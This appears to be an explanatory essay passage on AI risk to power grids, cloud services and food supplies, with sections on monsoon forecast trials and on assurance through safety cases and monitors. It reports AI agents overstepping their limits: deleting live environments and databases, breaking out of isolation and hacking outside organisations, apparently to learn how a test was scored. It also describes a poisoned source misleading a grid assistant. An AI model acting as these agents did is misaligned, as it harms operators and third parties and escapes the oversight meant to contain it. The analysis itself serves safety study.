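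Checking an AI assistant's recommendations takes time, even on a quiet day. If the assistant makes 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and each takes ten minutes to check properly, the checks take six hours and 40 minutes. An operator with other work will have to approve some recommendations unchecked. Some failures happen too fast for a person to approve a response. When data centres dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2026, the second wave disconnected ten seconds after the last attempt to restore the line.

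### The grid operator's decision

An operator with enough time still needs information that doesn't come from the assistant, because an attacker could corrupt one of the assistant's sources, as in Thapa and colleagues' power grid scenario. They don't give figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose three identical power lines together carry 900 megawatts (MW), or 300 MW each, and each can safely carry 400 MW. A fourth line is out for repair, but the attacker has changed a note on the grid's layout to list that line as working. The assistant recommends switching off one line for an inspection. According to the note, three lines would remain, each carrying 300 MW, but only two would actually remain, each carrying 450 MW, which is 50 MW above the safe limit.

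The recommendation looks normal because it follows the company's procedure. The operator could still catch the error by looking at the live meters. If four lines were working, each would carry 225 MW, but the meters show 300. Asking the assistant to check its advice would not help, because the assistant would read the same false note.

If the operator accepts the recommendation, they may have a few minutes to switch the third line back on before the other two overheat or disconnect. In Thapa and colleagues' version, the action then puts stress on neighbouring parts of the system, other tools reuse the false information, and it may be unclear whether the grid company or the assistant's supplier should deal with the fault. Control rooms normally run a separate calculation before switching off a line, which protects them as long as the calculation takes the layout from live measurements and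 not from the same notes.

### Agents that damaged or entered live systems

The best-documented dispute about an agent's authority concerns Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In December 2025, one of its services was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to delete the service's environment and rebuild it. AWS employees also described a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools.

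Amazon blamed "user error" and called AI's involvement a coincidence. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported that the tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that nobody else had to approve the changes. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the incident shows how an agent can inherit authority that nobody meant to give it. AWS later required a second person to review changes to live systems.

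The harm was small. The interruption affected a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon said the second incident affected no service that customers use.

Other agents have destroyed data. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. In April 2026 another agent deleted a start-up's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The second case was potentially worse because the agent also had authority over the backups, which normally make such a mistake reversible.

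In the most serious incidents of 2026, agents entered computers that their developers had not meant them to reach. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI in November over possible computer crimes (Marcus, 2026, *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*).

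Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. These cases show that an agent can act well beyond the authority its developer intended. There are no reports that they injured anyone or interrupted food, power or water supplies, so the known harm is far below even California's threshold.

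### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of computer failures disrupted email, flights and banking. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote on 17 November that AI appeared to be "partly responsible". He suggested that inexperienced people were producing faulty code with AI, that agents with internet access were causing damage, and that criminals and states were using AI to carry out attacks. He did not link any of these to a particular outage, and most of the explanations published so far give other causes.

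| Organisation | Stated cause | Detail published |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden software defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity | Full incident report |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A faulty router installation | Testimony to Congress, though the companies involved disagree |
| Workday, a payroll software company | A backup test that connected to live databases | Notices to customers |
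| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Brief statement |
| Apple | An internal update | Brief statement |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, later linked to a security patch | Brief statements |
| United Airlines | None | None |
| Marriott | A "technical issue" | None |

The brief statements come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), and the Workday explanation comes from International Business Times' *Workday Down?*. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that United's failure lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

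El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how a defect introduced in July stayed hidden for more than three months. On 12 November, while about 14 percent of capacity was off for maintenance, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, to servers that also handled email. As servers failed, other automatic software sent their traffic to the working servers and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers in North America had stopped responding. Microsoft's report rules out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

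That traffic software was at the top of the authority ladder, although it was not AI. Moving users away from a failed server is usually right, and waiting for approval would prolong most small failures. This time, moving users spread the overload. The outage lasted almost 24 hours and forced some British hospitals to cancel operations, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). One consultancy put the losses at about $7 billion, though, as with the CrowdStrike crash, lost work doesn't count towards California's threshold.

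The FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician kept installing a router despite difficulties, unaware of a defect in the main fibre-optic line. The installation flooded a backup line with traffic. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days, but the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it asked the manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer's parent company says it received no such request.

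The FAA had introduced an AI system for planning air traffic three days earlier, which encouraged suspicion. Officials denied any link, according to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*, and Bedford's account doesn't require one. Marcus also cited Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's remark that AI might be involved. But according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), Mullin was repeating an unnamed expert's theory and offered no technical evidence.

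AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly, by finding so many software flaws that companies have to rush to install fixes. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) cites a security firm's count of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The NSA outage fits this explanation best. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The two largest outages fit it poorly, because Microsoft traced its defect to a change made in July and the FAA's contractor was installing the router as part of a telecommunications upgrade.

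Some experts doubted that so many failures could happen in one week by chance. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the chief executive of a technology company argues that the failures probably shared a supplier, an update or some other dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but could not rule it out. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites an analysis that found the week's outages were probably the worst run in 13 years. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it may seem, because one of the almost 700 weeks in that period had to be the worst. United and Marriott have not explained their failures, so nobody outside those companies can check whether AI was involved.

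### Could a misaligned agent cause a catastrophe on purpose?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users don't want. Some researchers worry that a misaligned agent could cause great harm as part of a plan rather than by mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such an agent would not have to be conscious or hostile. The argument for this worry has five premises, and some have better evidence than others.

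1. Operators give agents authority over systems that many people rely on. This has begun in cloud computing, but there is no well-documented case of a language-model agent with free control of a power grid or water supply.
2. Some of those agents have goals that conflict with their operators' goals, and tests don't reveal it. The Hugging Face attack is partial evidence, because the agents did something OpenAI had not wanted, apparently to learn about a score.
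3. Causing harm would help an agent reach its goal. More resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action can be useful for many different goals. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this doesn't mean every capable AI will seek power. A blackout, for example, might also shut down the data centre on which the agent runs.
4. Nobody stops the agent in time. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. A week is longer than most water towers or cold stores can cover.
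5. The harm passes the stated threshold. No incident so far supports this premise. The agent would face the same obstacles as a human attacker, including backup supplies and staff who can work switches by hand.

One reply is that people can limit what an agent can do, however intelligent it is, by withholding access. A model with no connection to a floodgate can't open it. A utility can keep its most dangerous controls off every network, or install a link that lets readings out but no commands in. On this view, the first premise describes a choice that operators can refuse to make.

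The incidents of 2026 weaken this reply, because the agents got into organisations that had never given them access. An agent that is good at hacking can gain access wherever security is poor, and thousands of refrigeration controllers were open to the internet in November. It could also give someone with access a plausible reason to do what it cannot do itself, and the radiologists' results suggest that this might often work. Competition also adds pressure to grant access, since an agent that maintains cloud services is of little use unless it can change them.

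The reply is much stronger for equipment that an agent cannot reach through any network. An agent can open a hand-operated valve only by persuading someone to turn the wheel. For connected equipment, keeping out a misaligned agent takes much the same work as keeping out a human attacker. A water utility that leaves its controllers open to the internet is relying on every AI developer to contain its agents, including developers whose products the utility has never bought.

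## Whether AI raises or lowers the total risk

Food supplies and infrastructure already fail often, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. According to CSIS, 2.3 billion people, or 28 percent of the world's population, were moderately or severely food insecure in 2024. Famine and food shortages killed about 258,000 people in Somalia between late 2010 and early 2012, according to a study for FAO and the American famine-warning service FEWS NET. In 2026, India's monsoon brought 13 percent less rain than average, and Mint's *Monsoon rainfall in 2026 fourth-lowest since 2001, says IMD* (2026) reports that farmers planted 3.7 percent less land with rice than a year earlier. If AI reduced losses like these even slightly, it could prevent more deaths than its own failures cause. This is probably the strongest objection to concern about AI catastrophes, and answering it requires evidence on how much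 harm AI has prevented.

### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

Indian farmers who rely on rain have to guess when the monsoon will start. If they sow after the first shower and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die, but if they wait too long they lose part of the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38.8 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would start in their area, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the total cost at about 2.7 cents per farmer.

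*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which combines two AI weather models, from Google and ECMWF, with a statistical model of what farmers would expect without a forecast. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by 26 June knows that the monsoon hasn't started. For one part of India, past start dates alone give a 9 percent chance that it will start in the following week, but the chance rises to 42 percent once the statistical model accounts for the late start. At longer range, the AI models alone did not reliably beat the statistical model, so the researchers used the combination.

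They measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the monsoon starts that week, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the monsoon starts and 0.49 if it doesn't. The combined forecast scored 5 to 10 percent better than a forecast based on past dates alone in tests on the years 2000 to 2024, and about 20 percent better in 2025. The monsoon reached southern India early that year and then stalled, and the Innovation Commission reports that the forecasts predicted the pause three weeks ahead.

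There is much less evidence on what farmers gained. In a phone survey in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, but IANS mentions no comparison group, and some farmers might have changed their plans anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. PxD (Precision Development) is a non-profit that helped design the messages. Farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) received voice calls and texts, while those in 61 other blocks received only texts. The trial can therefore measure the effect of adding calls, but not the effect of the forecasts themselves. PxD listed it as completed but had posted no results by the end of July 2026.

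Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvest can't show whether a forecast was worth having. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed after a warning may harvest less if the drought doesn't come, but may still have been right to buy it. The paper proposes checking whether forecasts change farmers' decisions. That is a reasonable test of whether forecasts are useful to farmers, but it doesn't show whether the region's food supply has become safer.

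### What randomised trials have found

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial, which tested an earlier forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, not the 2025 AI system. The trial randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to receive the forecast, insurance or neither. The forecast was for an average monsoon. Farmers who had been too optimistic cut their cultivated land by 22 percent and produced 27 percent less than similar farmers without the forecast. But they earned more from other businesses and ended up with over $560 more in net savings, more than a tenth of their income. Farmers who had been too pessimistic produced 22 percent more, though their average profits hardly changed. The University of Chicago's claim that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes is hard to reconcile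 with these figures.

The trial also suggests how much damage a wrong forecast could do. About a third of the farmers had been too optimistic and a third too pessimistic, so their responses largely cancelled out. If their farms were equally productive and the remaining third changed nothing, total output fell by about 2 percent. In the extreme case where a forecast wrongly convinced every farmer that the season would be short, and all of them responded as the optimists did, output would fall by 27 percent. But the 2025 forecasts were local and came out weekly, so a later message could have corrected an early error, at least for farmers who had not yet planted.

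Other trials generally found benefits. The Innovation Commission counts six randomised trials of weather forecasts, and farmers changed their behaviour in five. In the sixth, in Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month on weather, prices and crops, and may have overlooked the forecasts. Estimates of the gain from four trials range from $5 to $141 per farmer. PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) reports clear benefits from digital advice of all kinds in 13 of the 15 trials that had a control group without such advice. These reviews aren't fully independent of the programmes. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-wrote the paper on the 2025 forecasts, sits on PxD's board and leads the Chicago laboratory that houses the Innovation Commission's secretariat.

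Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised access to a phone advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha. Yields rose modestly on average, but the risk of crop loss fell sharply, and the benefit was concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather. The Innovation Commission estimates that profits rose by $30 to $47 per farmer where there was too much rain, compared with $4.50 to $13 across all farmers. The trial tested digital advice in general rather than AI, but it shows that better information can help farmers most in bad weather.

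### Pests, famine and water

The evidence on pest warnings is mixed. In Bangladesh, a weather-based alert system for potato farmers raised yields by 7 percent, according to the Innovation Commission. India's National Pest Surveillance System, by contrast, uses machine learning. It covers 66 crops and has more than 10,000 users among extension workers, according to Voice&Data's *AI adoption accelerates in agriculture with new govt measures*. Those figures show how widely the system is used but don't measure how much of the harvest it saves.

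AI models can also predict hunger from food prices, weather and conflict, but an earlier warning saves lives only if governments and donors act on it. Tests on past crises can show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether aid would arrive sooner. In Somalia, forecasters had been warning of a crisis for months when the UN declared a famine in July 2011, and most of the aid came after the declaration.

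After lead contaminated the water in Flint, Michigan, the city had to replace its lead pipes but had poor records of which houses had them. University researchers trained a model to predict where the pipes were. In 2017, when the model guided much of the work, about 70 percent of digs found pipes that needed replacing, Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic in 2019. In 2018 a new contractor stopped using the model, and the share fell to about 15 percent. The drop exaggerates the model's benefit, because by 2018 crews had already dealt with many of the houses most likely to have lead pipes, and the city also wanted them to check unlikely ones.

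In all these cases, people decided what to do with the information, but many of the worst scenarios involve systems that act without approval. So the measured benefits support using AI for forecasts and advice, but they are not evidence for giving it more authority.

Projections for wider use go well beyond the trial results. PxD hopes AI forecasts will reach up to 250 million farmers. CSIS expects higher farm productivity to lower food prices and protect markets against shocks, but it also quotes a warning from US intelligence agencies that growing more food won't by itself make countries food-secure.

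### Average loss and extreme loss

As in the earlier example of a year of record heat, AI can help on average and still make the worst year worse. Whether people then go hungry depends largely on the region's reserves. Suppose a region loses 5 percent of its potential harvest every year without AI. With AI, it loses 3 percent in 99 years out of 100 and 40 percent in the other. The average loss with AI is

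0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 40 = 3.37 percent.

Over a century, AI saves the region more than one and a half full harvests. But suppose the region needs 95 units of grain a year, which is what it harvests without AI, and has 20 in store. In the bad year it harvests 60, empties the store and still falls 15 units short, about 16 percent of what it needs.

The region could prevent this by saving its extra grain. AI adds two units to the harvest in an ordinary year, so saving them for eight ordinary years would store 16 units, enough to cover the gap. There is about an 8 percent chance that the bad year comes before then. If the region feeds the extra grain to a larger dairy herd instead, it stays exposed to the shortage.

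The average loss depends little on how often the bad year occurs, and it is lower with AI unless such years come more often than about once every 18 years. But the risk of running out of food is ten times higher if the bad year comes once in 100 years than if it comes once in 1,000. Two analysts could therefore agree that AI raises average harvests and still disagree greatly about the risk of hunger.

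The example is biased against AI in one respect, because it leaves out the terrible years that real regions have without AI. Suppose a drought destroys 40 percent of the harvest once in 50 years, and AI forecasts cut that loss to 15 percent, which the store can cover. If AI also causes a 40 percent loss once in 100 years, the yearly chance of running short falls from 2 to 1 percent. If the forecasts don't help in a drought, that chance rises to about 3 percent.

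To choose between these cases, a government would need to know how often harvests fail badly without AI, how much AI helps in those years, how likely AI is to cause a new widespread failure, and how much grain people could reach. Weather and harvest records can help estimate how often harvests fail, trials can help measure how much AI helps, and stock surveys and trade data can help estimate how much grain is within reach. The chance of a new widespread failure is the hardest to estimate. AI weather models have had difficulty with record extremes, which is one reason to suspect that such a failure could coincide with an already bad year.

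### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less alarmed about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, leaving time to find faults and write rules. They recommend building resilience, meaning measures that limit harm whatever its cause, because experts disagree so much about catastrophic risks. They prefer this to restricting who may develop powerful models, partly because such restrictions could leave society relying on only a few models.

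The expectation of slow adoption fits power grids better than farm advice. PxD's monsoon forecasts reached 9.45 million farmers in a 2024 pilot, and the ministry's programme reached four times as many a year later. The farmers already had phones, so they needed no new equipment. Hundreds of hospitals also adopted Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers showed how poorly it could perform. But people still made the decisions in both cases, so neither shows that organisations will be as quick to let AI control equipment.

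Agricultural researchers have also argued for caution. *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, the 2022 article by Asaf Tzachor and colleagues discussed in earlier sections, recommends that developers first try farm AI in digital sandboxes, which are test environments separate from working farms, and include ecologists and rural anthropologists in the design. The researchers expect farming to benefit from AI, and two of them worked for CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, one of which was a partner in the Telangana trial.

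Pendleton and colleagues also want to keep the benefits of AI, but they think there is little time to prevent the problems. They compare its spread with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This comparison weakens the argument that slow adoption will give people time to fix faults, since some controllers are still open to the internet after three decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the same history supports their call for resilience, and the two sides disagree more about urgency than about what to build.

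### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely one is. Five years without one would occur 95 percent of the time if the annual chance were 1 percent, and 99.5 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 49 percent chance after those five years. This calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but most AI in critical sectors has so far had little authority, and in ten years it may have more authority and more users.

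The forecast in the Telangana trial shows how a clean record can mislead. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, but only about 73 percent of the time when researchers tested it on fifty years of data. A forecast that is right 73 percent of the time has only about a 4 percent chance of being right ten times in a row, so the recent forecasts may have been more accurate. But the chance is 35 percent for a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, so ten correct years can't show that a forecast is almost always right.

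A vague scenario in which AI ruins a harvest is poor evidence, because it would sound just as plausible if the real chance were one in a million. A scenario can be tested if it specifies the system, the number of farms that rely on it, the time needed to repair it and the stocks available meanwhile. Records of near misses would also help, particularly if they showed how many operators each fault reached. Farms have no routine system for reporting such faults, and a smallholder who loses a crop after bad advice from an AI system may never tell the supplier, so AI may look safer than it is.

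Several observations could change the minds of people on either side.

| What to observe | Result that would suggest AI lowers the risk | Result that would suggest AI raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Harvests in very bad weather | Farms with AI advice lose less than similar farms without it | They lose as much or more |
| Errors in forecasts and advice | Errors fall in different places and years | Many districts get the same wrong advice in one season |
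| Faults in shared systems | Suppliers fix them well before stocks run out | Repairs often take longer than stocks last |
| Trials with the AI switched off | Staff maintain supply for as long as a repair would take | Staff can't, or managers stop holding the trials |
| Systems with more authority | Serious near misses become rarer as use grows | Near misses grow faster than use |

Researchers could already make one of these observations in India. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that India's weather office launched its own AI monsoon forecasts in May 2026 for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. One of the driest monsoons in 25 years followed. Comparing crop losses in those blocks with losses in similar blocks outside the scheme would give some evidence of how much AI forecasts help in a dry year.

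## Showing that one AI system is safe enough to deploy

Whether AI raises or lowers the total risk, someone has to decide whether to deploy a particular system. Assurance means giving good reasons to believe that a system is safe for a stated use. The use matters because a sprayer that is safe in a fenced wheat field may be dangerous in a vineyard beside a school.

Testing, certification and security all contribute to assurance, but none is enough alone. A test shows how the system behaved in the conditions the testers tried. A certificate records that a product met a standard or a law, so it is only as good as that standard or law. Security protects a system from intruders. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, uses "safety" for physical harm to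 people and property and "security" for the protection of information and computers. A sprayer needs both, because either a driving error or an intruder who takes over the steering could cause an accident.

### Defining where the machine may work

The example below applies the steps to a hypothetical crop sprayer that drives itself through cereal fields, recognises weeds with a camera and opens individual nozzles above them. The figures are illustrative.

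The developer begins by defining the operating conditions. This sprayer may work only in daylight, in fairly flat, fenced fields with no public footpath, where the crop is less than 30 centimetres tall. It may drive at up to 2 metres per second, and only in winds between 1 and 4 metres per second. The wind has a lower limit because in very still air a fine mist of spray can stay together and drift off the field.

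The machine or the farmer must be able to check each condition. "Good visibility" is too vague, but a machine can check whether its scanner detects a reflector 20 metres ahead. Clear limits reduce the danger of distribution shift but can't remove it, because nobody can list every way next year's fields may differ from the training data.

### Finding the hazards

Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used method for finding hazards. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured walker or a poisoned stream. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Here the farmer sets the job, a supervisor can stop the machine from a tablet, the main computer steers and opens the nozzles, and sensors report back. For each command in the diagram, the analysts check four ways it could be unsafe.

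| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the command "spray" |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't give it when it should | Nozzles stay shut and weeds survive |
| The system gives it when it shouldn't | Nozzles open near a person or in a strong wind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Nozzles open before the machine has left the ditch behind |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Nozzles stay open after the machine stops and soak one spot |

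The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. The sprayer might spray in a strong wind because its wind sensor has jammed. Or the sensor might report metres per second while the program treats the number as kilometres per hour, so that a wind of 6 metres per second is read as 1.7. In the second case every part works as its maker intended, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. STPA is good at catching such mismatches, but it gives no probabilities and can't show that the list of hazards is complete.

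Hazards are easy to miss even in a short example. CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that is considering AI to predict when a generator will need repair. The only risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. They leave out the opposite error, in which the AI misses a fault and the generator fails. They also require false alarms to be "rare" without giving a number, so no test could show whether the system meets that requirement.

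### Safety requirements and authority

The developer next turns each hazard into a requirement that someone can test. Suppose the sprayer takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. From 2 metres per second, it travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it stops in 2 metres. From 4 metres per second, it would need 6 metres. The speed limit is therefore a safety measure. The developer could also reasonably require the scanner to detect a person from at least 4 metres away, which is twice the stopping distance at 2 metres per second.

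The developer also limits what the machine is allowed to do. The sprayer may slow down, stop or close its nozzles by itself, but it may not leave the mapped field, raise its own speed limit or switch to another chemical. If it stops for a person, a supervisor must restart it. Thapa and colleagues call this approach "bounded deployment". The AI system has few permissions and connections, its actions can be undone, and some of them need a person's approval, so one error can do only limited damage. Approval is the least dependable of these limits, since people often accept a machine's wrong suggestion.

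### A simple monitor that can stop the machine

The weed-recognition model may have millions of parameters, and nobody can check its response to every possible picture. A common solution is to add a much simpler monitor that can stop the sprayer. The monitor checks that the sprayer is inside the field, within its speed and wind limits, and clear of obstacles. It also checks that the main computer is still sending a regular signal. If any check fails, it cuts the power to the wheels and the pump. Its program may be only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than the model.

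The monitor needs its own sensors and power supply, and the main computer must not be able to override it. Even then, the two may fail together. Suppose the camera misses 1 percent of the people in the sprayer's path and the monitor's laser scanner also misses 1 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each device's misses occur in thick dust that blocks both, they miss the same person about once in 200 cases, or 50 times as often. Adding a third optical sensor would help little. A pressure-sensitive bumper would help more, as would a rule that stops the sprayer when the scanner can no longer detect its reflector.

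Such a monitor works best where stopping is safe. A stationary sprayer harms nobody, but a cold store that stops cooling loses its food, and a power grid that stops causes a blackout. For those systems, the monitor has to switch to a working backup, such as a plain thermostat for the cold store. The monitor also can't catch an error that stays within its limits. For example, if it checks only the sprayer's location and speed, it won't detect that the model is applying 20 percent too much weedkiller.

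False alarms can also make a monitor ineffective. If someone enters the sprayer's path once in 1,000 hours and the monitor stops the sprayer for a shadow once every two hours, there are 500 false stops for each real one. A farmer in a hurry may disconnect the monitor. For this reason, CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

### How many hours of testing are enough?

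Suppose the sprayer has worked for n hours without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in that time is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. This gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

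| Rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 sprayers working 300 hours a season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | A tenth of a season |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | One season |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 100 seasons |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 100,000 seasons |

A single failure raises the requirement in the second row from 30,000 to about 47,000 hours. Even a machine twice as good as the target, with a true rate of one failure in 20,000 hours, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure.

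The calculation assumes that the machine stays the same throughout testing. If the developer updates the software each month during a three-month season, each version is tested for only 10,000 hours, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300 hours. The developer can count the earlier hours only with good reason to think that the update didn't affect the failure in question. That is much easier to argue for an unchanged monitor than for a retrained neural network.

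It also assumes that the hours are independent, which they aren't if all 100 sprayers work in one region in one dry summer. Suppose the scanner fails in a kind of fog that occurs in one year out of five. There is an 80 percent chance that no such fog occurs during the fleet's test season, and when it does, every machine may fail in the same week. For a cause like this, the number of seasons tested matters more than the number of hours. At the 95 percent confidence level, one season without a failure rules out only a yearly chance of failure above 95 percent, and ten such seasons rule out a chance above 26 percent.

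Even a true rate of one failure in 10,000 hours may not be reassuring once a product sells well. If farmers buy 10,000 sprayers and use each for 300 hours a year, the machines work 3 million hours and fail about 300 times. Farms could probably cope with 300 failures spread over the year, but the test provides almost no evidence about whether they would all happen on the same day.

Testing is not practical for the last row of the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate failure rates below one in 10 million hours, which aircraft controls need. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 100 machines running day and night more than 3,400 years. Using several programs that check each other doesn't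 avoid the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which would take just as much testing.

### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A real one may run to hundreds of pages, but the core of the argument for one of the sprayer's hazards fits in a table.

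| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its stated conditions, the sprayer hits a person less than once in a million hours |
| Argument | People enter its path less than once in 1,000 hours, and it fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 of them |
| Evidence about people | 19 people entered the path in 30,000 hours on trial farms |
| Evidence about stopping | The sprayer touched none of the moving dummies in 3,000 staged tests |
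| Evidence about conditions | The monitor stopped the machine in all 500 tests outside its limits |
| Weakest link | All the dummies stood or walked in clear air |

The argument multiplies two small rates, so it requires far fewer hours than testing the claim directly. If 19 people enter the path in 30,000 hours, the 95 percent upper bound on that rate is about 0.93 per 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a contact rule out a rate of failure to stop above 1 in 1,000. A team that runs 20 staged tests an hour can finish them in 150 hours, while waiting for 3,000 people to wander into the path would take more than 4 million hours.

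The staged tests are the weakest evidence because real people don't always behave like the dummies. Suppose 2 percent of people in the sprayer's path are crouching or lying down, and the sprayer fails to detect half of them. It would then fail to stop for 1 percent of people and could hit one person every 100,000 hours, ten times the claimed rate. The developer could repeat the tests with crouching dummies, add a heat sensor or require the farmer to check the field first. It could also weaken the claim to match the evidence.

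Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can fail badly if its writers start from the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed a serious fire hazard. A reviewer who is paid to find the weakest part of a safety case, and who doesn't work for the developer, is some protection against this.

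### Watching the machine in use

The assumptions in the safety case need monitoring as much as the machine does. If a farm logs five people in the sprayer's path in a month, that is more than the safety case assumes, so the argument no longer holds for that farm, even if the sprayer stopped for all five. The argument also fails if the farmer lets the crop grow taller than 30 centimetres before spraying.

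Thapa and colleagues' criteria for assurance include the time from detecting a problem to containing it. If 100 sprayers each treat 10 hectares an hour, a wrong dose that takes two hours to notice and stop affects 2,000 hectares. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to a method without AI. For example, if the share of the field that an AI sprayer treats suddenly doubles, the farm might park it and hire a driver to use an ordinary sprayer. This works only if both are still available.

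### What the standards ask for

Several standards cover parts of this process. Under ISO 25119, which deals with the safety-related parts of control systems on farm machinery, the manufacturer rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a performance level from *a* to *e*, with higher levels requiring more reliable hardware and stricter software development. This method works well for a brake circuit but less well for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on its training data and even a careful review of its code reveals little about what it will do.

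ISO 18497 applies more directly to the sprayer. Its 2024 edition covers partly automated and autonomous farm machines, with separate parts on design, obstacle protection, operating zones and testing. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, deals with AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It sorts AI technology into three classes: one for which existing safety standards are enough, one that needs extra methods, and one for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements.

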